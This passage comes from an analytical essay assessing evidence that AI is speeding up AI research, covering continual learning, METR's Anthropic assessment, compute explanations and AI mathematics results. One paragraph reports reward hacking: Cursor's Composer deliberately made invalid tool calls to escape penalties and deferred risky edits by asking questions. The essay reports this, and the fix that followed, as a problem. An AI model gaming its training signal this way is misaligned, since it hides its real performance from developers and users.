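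The length of the wait also depends on whether ideas or labour are scarce. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought long timelines quite likely, but suspected that this limitation would last only until someone found a "magic trick", as had happened with reasoning. Patel had used the same history to argue that the wait could be long, since two years passed between GPT-4 and o1 even though the method looks simple in retrospect. Mowshowitz guessed that building o1 took only about four months once OpenAI knew the idea worked. If so, most of the delay went on finding the idea and committing to it, which faster experiments could speed up.

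Patel now answers his own objection by arguing that narrow skill at AI research is enough to produce learning methods that work generally.

### The broadly deployed intelligence explosion

In 2025, Patel pictured AI becoming superhuman through a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of a model working in different jobs would pool their experience, so that the model would in effect learn every job at once. Most writers instead imagined AIs writing the code for smarter successors inside a laboratory, and perhaps designing better chips. Patel thought this missed the main way that anyone gets better at anything, which is experience in the field.

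Millidge suggested to him how the pooling might work. Agents would do paid work, and the company would then distil what they had learned into a central model, which means training that model to reproduce what the separate agents could do. Each agent could be quite specialised, with a general reasoning core and the knowledge its own job required.

Greenblatt noted that such an explosion might be slow if learning took a lot of computing power. He estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected AI companies to soon do training runs of 10²⁷ operations, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. An AI that learned as well as the best people, using the same amount of computation, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. He concluded that early systems would either learn less from each experience or use more computation to learn from it.

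Learning less from each experience matters less when an AI has many copies. The reader who commented on the December essay imagined a collective of AIs that needed 1,000 times more data than a person but could still master a new job faster, because tens of thousands of copies were gathering data. This would work for consulting, where the copies can serve many clients at once, but not for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to learn from 1,000 different wars.

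In December, Patel forecast that human-level continual learning would take another 5 to 10 years of gradual progress, based on the history of in-context learning. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" showed that GPT-3 was good at picking up tasks from a few examples, and later models have kept improving at it. The intelligence explosion he expected would also be slower than one inside a laboratory, because the AIs would have to find employers and then spend time doing the work.

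### Continual learning in 2026

Prominent researchers disagreed about the obstacle from the start. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sutskever agreed with Patel when he came on the podcast, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence to the contrary. The products that followed relied mostly on better notes. Anthropic's product announcement, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, includes a testimonial from a customer who calls the feature "continuous learning" and reports 97% fewer first-pass errors. The customer's description fits Patel's prediction that something under roughly that name would go on sale in 2026.

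Newer models do make better use of notes. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that keeping files between attempts at the card game Slay the Spire improved the model's play three times as much as it improved the play of Opus 4.8, an earlier model. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 essay, predicts that this kind of memory will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. It also reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored the note.

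The most careful test so far comes from Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*. They gave AI systems sequences of related tasks with something hidden to learn. In one, a system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, using as few queries as it can, and halfway through the database changes. The researchers ran each system twice, once with its experience of earlier tasks and once starting afresh every time, and calculated

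gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, had an average gain of 25.4% over six fields. A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%. Claude learned most clearly in forecasting furniture sales and mapping radio channels, and hardly at all in poker or in estimating survival from medical studies. Asawa and colleagues often saw systems keep a wrong early belief after feedback had contradicted it.

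The comparison between kinds of memory supports Patel's saxophone analogy. With a notepad that the model updated itself, Sonnet 4.6 gained 18.2%, while GPT-5.4's gain fell from 20.1% to 7.8%. Mem0, an automatic memory system, did about as well as the full history, so condensing experience does not always lose what matters. But full histories eventually outgrow the context window, and the test sequences had at most 120 tasks, far fewer than a worker does in six months.

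The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page lists no models newer than those of spring 2026, so it has no scores for Fable 5 or GPT-6. It also has no human scores, although Snorkel AI is working on some, so nobody can yet say how a 25% gain compares with what a person would achieve. The researchers did not test any system that changes its weights as it learns.

The programming-software company Cursor does update its model's weights based on use, and its system is the nearest thing so far to Patel's pooled learning. Cursor described how it retrains the model, Composer, in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights and checks the result for regressions,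 in a cycle that takes about five hours. In a trial, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor at first discarded examples containing invalid tool calls, so the model began making invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it put off risky edits by asking questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues corrected both problems. Both illustrate Greenblatt's point about judging one's own work reliably, which should be harder in jobs where nobody accepts or rejects an edit within the hour.

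Cursor's system pools experience but does not learn like an employee. Every user gets the same updated model, which reflects what programmers in general prefer, though the company is exploring versions for particular organisations. Training a separate model on one person's habits would be harder, because the method needs large batches of feedback. A network can also lose old skills as it learns new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls this problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

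In late November 2026, Patel still said that one of the main differences between people and current AIs is how quickly people master an unfamiliar video game. So the obstacle remained when he changed his forecast, but he no longer believed that AIs must overcome it before they can take over AI research.

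## Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research

Before turning to mathematics, Patel cites an outside assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI's figures on how heavily its researchers use coding agents, and Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research its model Claude "leads". He takes these as strong evidence that AI is dramatically speeding up progress at the leading companies. Only the assessment of Anthropic measures how fast the models are improving. The other figures measure how much researchers use AI, and inferring the speed of progress from them requires several further assumptions.

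### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, eight days before Patel's essay. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, mostly for analysing the data.

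The evaluators did not test Anthropic's unreleased models, and had not asked to, but they saw the models' scores and the dates when each became available to most of the staff. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers these dates some of the most useful information in the assessment. Outsiders know only when a model went on sale, and by then staff may have been using it for some time to help build its successor.

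To calculate a rate of progress, METR needed one scale for models built years apart. No single test provides one, because a test that was hard for the models of 2024 is often too easy for those of 2026. The research group Epoch AI designed its Epoch Capabilities Index to solve this problem, and Anthropic has its own version, called AECI. The index combines many benchmarks by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model at the same time. In simplified form,

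expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Acceleration is then the ratio of two slopes. If the index rose ten points a year in the earlier period and nineteen points a year in the later one, the acceleration would be 1.9.

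METR's main analysis found that Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But as Brinsa points out, the interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. It also doesn't account for uncertainty about the scale. Ten points near the top of the index may be a bigger or smaller step than ten points lower down, depending on how one assumes difficulty varies among tasks. Under other reasonable assumptions, METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

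When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible reasons. If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, the later rise looks steeper than it was, and 1.4 is probably closer to the truth. If other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, including them distorts the comparison, and 1.9 is the better estimate.

The choice of baseline also affects how large the speedup looks. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes what followed look faster. METR's baseline also begins before the first reasoning models came out, so it partly compares their pace with that of an older kind of system. Epoch AI found strong signs of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures of AI progress, apparently because reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models. But the switch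 to reasoning models can't explain why progress sped up in late 2025 in particular, about a year after o1.

The unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more plausible. The public models alone could be explained by a single large jump, Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the newer internal models rule this out, noting that they raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

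METR based its overall conclusion on more than the index. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they said they wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They also thought that factors other than AI probably contributed a lot at first, in late 2025.

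Patel summarises the conclusion accurately. He keeps METR's "likely" and its restriction to well-scoped tasks, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits from its one-line summary. He rounds eleven weeks up to three months, and compares today's pace with "a year ago", whereas METR uses an average over nineteen months. His more important omissions are the range of estimates, the 1.4 figure and the redactions. He reports that Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace without mentioning that the evaluators could easily imagine a figure of 1.3.

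### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

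Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. The redacted case may be stronger, but METR also wrote that much of that evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". Some smaller facts also affect how much to trust the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future.

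Anthropic's own documents provide some support for the estimate. In the public version of its August risk report, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under twofold. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. These figures and the index data all come from Anthropic's records, so the figures do not independently confirm the estimate.

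The question matters for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), written the day after METR's assessment appeared, describes the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, plausibly because of automation. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. But the fastest earlier rate is a higher baseline than METR's average, particularly if that average includes a slow stretch. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

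The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If so, the evaluators were not confirming what they already believed, which is somewhat reassuring because the public has to take so much on trust.

### OpenAI's spending on coding agents

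According to OpenAI, the 10% of its researchers who use AI most were each using about $1,000 a day of internal coding agents at the beginning of summer 2026. These agents are programs that write, run and correct code with little supervision. By the end of August, the figure was over $7,000 a day, which would come to about $1.75 million per researcher over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI presumably would not allow this if it thought the agents achieved nothing, although its real costs may be lower if the figures are based on customer prices.

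But spending is an input to research. It rises when researchers give agents work they used to do themselves, and also when an agent tries a problem twenty times and discards nineteen of the attempts. Some of the money may pay for work that nobody would have done by hand. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, gives examples from his workplace, such as a program that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks, and suggests that such code might be worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code (Kwa 2026). And the top 10% of researchers could spend this much even if most researchers used agents only moderately.

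The rate of increase is even weaker evidence of how fast research is moving. Sevenfold growth in about three months means doubling roughly every month. After another year at that pace, each of these researchers' usage would cost about $17 million a day, so the growth must slow soon, whether or not the agents become more useful. The figures do show how quickly working habits changed over one summer, so a study of AI-assisted research from early 2026 may already be out of date.

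### The 26% of research that Claude leads

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led over 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The company based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work that counted as led by Claude. Models may overrate another model's contribution, but a constant bias would be unlikely to make a flat trend look like such a large rise, so the direction of change is more trustworthy than the level.

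Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't show how much faster the company's research is moving. Suppose Anthropic's staff still lead 100 equally valuable projects and Claude leads 35 more. Claude then leads 26% of the total, but the company does only 35% more research, or less if Claude's projects are minor. The result is the same if Claude takes over 35 of the original projects and the people who led them start 35 new ones. Claude-led work could therefore make research about 1.35 times as fast. For the speed to double, AI would also have to speed up the projects people lead. It may well do so, since much of its help consists of writing code under their direction.

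According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". This is compatible with Anthropic's 26% figure, because Claude leads projects under supervision, and those projects may not be the most important ones. The figure therefore does not measure how close Anthropic is to the automated researcher in Patel's forecast.

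### Faster researchers and faster progress

In informal Slack polls in October, which Anthropic's staff answered with emoji, they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average at their own work. METR's assessment treated this as very loose evidence. The figure measures labor uplift (how many times faster researchers do their work because of AI), not acceleration (how many times faster the models improve).

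In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt defines a fourfold uplift as one where Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but employees who could do four hours' work of any kind in every hour. Most people answering a quick poll don't have that definition in mind, and may be thinking of the tasks where AI helped most. In METR's early 2025 experiment, experienced open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

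METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but the data became unreliable because more and more programmers declined to take part rather than work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). This probably excluded many of the programmers AI helped most. Surveys can also be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the wording. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

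Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code written. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helped with nothing else. Under those assumptions, a standard economic model gives an uplift of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The uplift falls to around two if programmers also write longer code for the same job when they use AI, as METR's did. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5.

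Getting from uplift to acceleration takes two more steps. Researchers need experimental compute, the computing power they use to test ideas, and a faster researcher may simply wait longer for a free processor. Greenblatt's rough formula for progress in algorithms and other software is

software progress = (labor)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45.

Models also improve because developers train them with more compute, which does not depend on how fast anyone writes code. Cotra estimates labor uplift by working backwards from METR's result. If overall progress is twice as fast and training compute is growing as before, software progress must have more than doubled, perhaps to 2.5 or 3 times its old rate. If labor and experimental compute are about equally important, labor uplift must be roughly the square of that increase. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3 for software progress,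 which gives a labor uplift of 4 to 9. She then raises her estimate to perhaps 10, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and notes that this is close to the 12 in the Slack polls.

A worked example shows how much depends on experimental compute. Suppose an index used to rise 10 points a year, a third of it from training compute and two thirds from software, and now rises 20 points a year, an acceleration of 2. If training compute still contributes 3.3 points, software must contribute 16.7, up from 6.7, so software is progressing 2.5 times as fast. Each row of the table below produces that 2.5-fold speedup on Greenblatt's formula. The last column divides the credit in proportion to the logarithms of the two factors, so two equal factors would get half each. The calculation ignores the possibility that new ideas are getting harder to find.

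| Labor uplift from AI | Experimental compute, relative to its earlier trend | Acceleration of overall progress | AI's share of the software speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 1.0 | 2 | 100% |
| 3.8 | 1.5 | 2 | 80% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 66% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 55% |
| 1.3 | 5.6 | 2 | 16% |

Someone who knows only that progress has doubled can't tell which row describes Anthropic. METR's tentative 80% would match the second row, where AI makes researchers nearly four times as fast and the company gives them 50% more compute than the old trend implied. An uplift of 12 would make overall progress almost three times as fast with no extra compute. To reconcile the Slack polls with METR's factor of two, one has to think that good ideas are already getting much harder to find, as Cotra does, or that the staff exaggerated.

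### Experimental compute as a rival explanation

Karthik Tadepalli's main objection is that METR may have credited AI with progress that came from more computing power. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but, Tadepalli notes, not in experimental compute. If experimental compute had reached twice its trend level, Greenblatt's model implies that overall progress would have been 1.24 times as fast with no help from AI.

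He also has reason to think that researchers' compute did grow, because a company gets more out of each processor when AI lets its researchers prepare more experiments. He writes that it would be "crazy" for Anthropic to see its researchers become drastically more productive and not increase their compute. Dylan Patel's remarks in August that labs were moving computing power from customers to research suggest that companies were doing something like this.

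Six days later, Tadepalli (2026) quantified this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, assuming that Anthropic scaled up its research compute in proportion to the uplift from AI. Under that assumption, the exponents in Greenblatt's formula assign 55% of the credit to AI and 45% to compute. This reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to 44%, so AI would still be the largest single cause but would no longer account for most of it.

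The interviews give mixed evidence on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. This is what we would expect if AI were speeding up research, but running all those experiments also required enough processors. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question.

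METR had better information than Tadepalli. By its own account, quoted by Mowshowitz, it saw Anthropic's analyses of the AI speed-up and figures for training compute in each domain. It may have allowed for experimental compute in reasoning that the public can't read. Tadepalli's assumption is also strong. Anthropic would have had to buy the extra processors or divert them from training runs and paying customers, and each further processor diverted would have meant a greater loss of revenue or model quality. Such a company would probably increase experimental compute by less than the uplift, which would leave AI with more than 44% of the credit.

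"Due to AI" is ambiguous here. If Anthropic gave researchers more compute because AI had made them more productive, then AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. For the past year, the distinction between AI and compute mostly affects how we label the causes. It matters much more for Patel's forecast, because a company can copy an AI researcher almost at once but has to wait for chips and electricity. If compute caused nearly half of the acceleration, a shortage of it could slow progress later even when there is no shortage of labor.

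*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Kwa argued in July that compute wasn't slowing research much, because it was tripling every year. With Greenblatt's exponents, tripling compute multiplies research input by about 1.6 even if labor stays the same. But some of that growth was already part of the earlier trend, so not all of it counts as acceleration.

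### What researchers would give up for AI

Tadepalli also doubts that labor uplift is as high as the polls suggest. In an earlier explainer he had used an uplift of seven, which was enough to account for an AI speed-up of about 1.6. He later calculated that an uplift of seven would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experimental compute, than go back to working without frontier models. He suspected few people at Anthropic would agree with either statement.

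The 91% follows from Greenblatt's formula. An uplift of seven multiplies software progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9, and a company would have to cut its compute to about 9% of its current level to slow progress by the same factor. Adding researchers helps less than speeding up the existing ones, and the 98% is roughly the cut that results if 49 times as many researchers achieve only seven times as much. That rule may be reasonable for modest changes, but nobody has tested it on a laboratory that lost 49 of every 50 staff and their knowledge. The compute version is therefore the fairer test of intuition, though it still sounds extreme.

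OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute or headcount they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. By Tadepalli's account, the median answer was 30% of compute or 40% of headcount. Losing 30% of compute multiplies software progress by 0.7^0.45, or 0.85, and offsetting that takes a labor uplift of about 1.3. The headcount answer also gives about 1.3. Tadepalli calculates that this uplift would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12. He expects the true figure to be only slightly higher.

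The two answers agree, which is reassuring, and asking what people would sacrifice probably makes them think harder than asking for a multiple. Tadepalli points out that someone who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to say 1,100% more productive. But the survey compared frontier AI with GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model that could already program well, rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total uplift would be nearly 2. The survey also concerned OpenAI, where the uplift may differ from Anthropic's, and a median may not reflect a small group of researchers who have completely changed how they work. So 1.3 is best understood as a low estimate of what AI has added since late 2025, and it is far below the 3.8 that would fit METR's 80%.

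### Google DeepMind's return

If better internal models speed up research, the companies that have them should pull further ahead. Tadepalli had expected this and had counted Google DeepMind out. The research firm SemiAnalysis had also counted Google DeepMind out, arguing that it was no longer a frontier laboratory and pointing to departures from its reinforcement learning teams. About six months before Tadepalli wrote, the public model to judge Google by was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was far behind Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Pro. But by November, Google's Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon were doing extremely well on benchmarks.

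Tadepalli had not seen a good explanation of how DeepMind could catch up while using weaker internal models if having strong ones were decisive. He added that DeepMind's own results on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. He took this as evidence that AI uplift was not yet critical to frontier progress.

Google's return is fairly weak evidence about Anthropic. A company that is behind can learn from what its rivals publish and sell, while the leader has to find the next improvement itself. Google may also have used more compute, or have gained a lot from AI too. As Tadepalli concedes, DeepMind's internal models are probably still behind, and a comparison of public models doesn't show by how much. Google's return is clearer evidence against the idea that an early lead in automated research is already impossible to overturn, though METR had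 not claimed this.

### METR's capability update of 20 November

Two weeks after the assessment, METR published new test results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". METR tested public models, so the results can't be used to check what it saw of Anthropic's unreleased ones.

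METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which rates a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to do it. On the original chart, the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months, an increase of about eightfold a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR has now added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continue to improve exponentially. This progress is very fast, but it would support METR's finding of acceleration only if the doubling time had fallen below four months.

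The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that the models struggled with open-ended tasks.

Progress at Anthropic could still have doubled despite these failures, because people there can decide which questions are worth asking while AI writes the code and runs the experiments. But an AI as good as the best human researchers would have to be able to design a useful evaluation, which is part of METR's everyday research.

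## Mathematics as a preview of AI research

The models in METR's tests did worst on work that required judgment. Checking a mathematical proof requires very little judgment, and AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in almost any other field. Patel calls this "a really important update" for him because he expects AI to make similar progress in AI research.

### From four-digit sums to open problems

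Patel traces AI's progress in mathematics from unreliable addition in 2023 to the Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He says that in 2024 models could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. In 2025 a model won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, and early in 2026 AI began solving open research problems.

He cites no test for the addition, and his description of 2024 is too harsh, though progress since then has been rapid. That summer Google DeepMind released AlphaProof, a specialised system that could solve problems of IMO standard, as Bryan Wang notes in *Mathematics in the Age of Machines*. By the end of the year o1, given long enough to think, could score about 80% on the easier AIME. Patel's description better fits the general-purpose models of early 2024. A researcher quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025)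 recalled that AI companies were then still testing new models on grade-school problems.

In July 2025 an OpenAI language model reached a gold-medal score at the IMO, although Scientific American reported that it did not answer the sixth and last question. The model spent hours reasoning, compared with seconds for o1.

The next step involved the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists more than 1,200 of them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two amateurs in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving batches of them to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. On Christmas morning they announced a solution to problem 333, but a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. By 4 January 2026 Barreto and Price had a proof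 of problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Patel mentions two reasonable doubts people had at this stage, that the answers were already in print or that nobody had seriously tried to solve them.

Neither doubt applied to the unit distance conjecture, which an unreleased OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid of points has 180 such pairs, and cleverer arrangements have more. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number could never grow much faster than *n*, staying below *n*^(1+ε) for every ε > 0 once *n* is large enough. The model used algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, to find arrangements that break this limit. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called the construction "intimidating".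 He had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Four mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture.

On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, including new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 in tokens, which Willison (2026) took to mean $2,000 per solution. Either way, each solution cost less than a mathematician's monthly salary.

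### How OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations model a fluid as a continuous substance and describe how it moves. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. The proof settles the prize problem by establishing two of the four statements in its official formulation. OpenAI announced it on 8 September, nine weeks before Patel's essay, though he remembers the gap as "about a month".

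The work began on 1 September, after OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They used a new internal model, much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, to run groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems at once. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received versions of the problem that required proving that flows stay smooth, and others received versions that required disproving it. People often lose years trying to prove something false. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, had suggested this kind of division to Patel a few months earlier, in the interview *Grant Sanderson*.

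The agents also had some easier problems. Nearly 100 of them spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity (the internal friction that smooths out a flow). The agents found an Euler flow that breaks down, which surprised the researchers. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

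The successful group had received such help. It had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step.

A wrong proof would have failed the Lean check, but the check came at the end. During the search, the agents had to tell promising ideas from bad ones mostly by other means. This fits Patel's earlier remark to Sanderson that Lean probably mattered little to AI's progress in mathematics. The reasoning that OpenAI released for the unit distance problem contained no Lean.

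The 88 hours are also elapsed time rather than total work. If 10,000 agents ran throughout, they worked 880,000 hours, or 440 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Patel could fairly answer that his point is precisely that a company with enough processors can start 10,000 copies of a model, while no university can hire 10,000 mathematicians for four days.

People still made important decisions, such as choosing the problems and moving agents once they saw the value of the Euler result. They also had help from the rumour about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes after learning that the pair were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denies seeing their work, but it cannot rule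 out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. OpenAI says the pair did not yet have a Navier–Stokes solution that it could have copied. Even so, a hint that a famous problem is within reach is useful to anyone deciding where to send 10,000 agents.

### The Riemann hypothesis, a week after the essay

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis limits how far the count of primes below a given number can stray from a simple estimate. Kai Williams (2026) also reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on the same day Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

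The Riemann proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Alpöge abandoned a written version as unreadable after it passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*. The day after the announcement, the Lean community declared "full confidence" in the proof, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). According to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the checkers had to establish that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that the proof does not exploit a bug in Lean.

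This process was slower and had more human involvement than the one Patel describes for Navier–Stokes. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) relates his account that he led the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. By contrast, most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

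The mathematician Terence Tao predicted something like Alpöge's method when Patel interviewed him earlier in 2026 for *Terence Tao*. Tao doubted that fully autonomous attempts were the right way to approach problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, and thought smart people with extremely powerful AI tools might solve such a problem. He was right about the Riemann hypothesis but looks less right about Navier–Stokes, where people organised the search and the agents supplied the mathematics.

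### Connections between distant fields

Roughly two years before writing the essay, Patel asked Dario Amodei why language models, which know so much about so many fields, were not connecting ideas to make discoveries. He thought even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice, for example, that one drug might treat two conditions.

The unit distance result is a connection of this kind. So is the solution to Erdős problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. The solution used a Markov chain, a tool from probability theory, and Sanderson thought a specialist who heard the basic idea could have worked out the rest. He calls such connections "lightning bolts" between fields and expects many more over the next few years. Patel admitted to him that he had got what he asked for and was now moving the goalposts by asking for new concepts.

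Patel has his answer for mathematics, where models can make new connections, some of them important. But his own example came from medicine, where these results are much weaker evidence. A mathematician can reject a bad connection by finding the step where the proof fails, while a doctor may need a clinical trial. Models could already be suggesting good ideas about drugs that no one can tell apart from the bad ones.

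### Counting the failures

Tao gave Patel a reason to be careful with lists of AI successes. He said systematic studies found that an AI tool solved any given Erdős problem perhaps 1% or 2% of the time, but companies can try many problems and announce the ones that work. Almost all of the first 50 or so Erdős problems that AI solved had practically no earlier literature.

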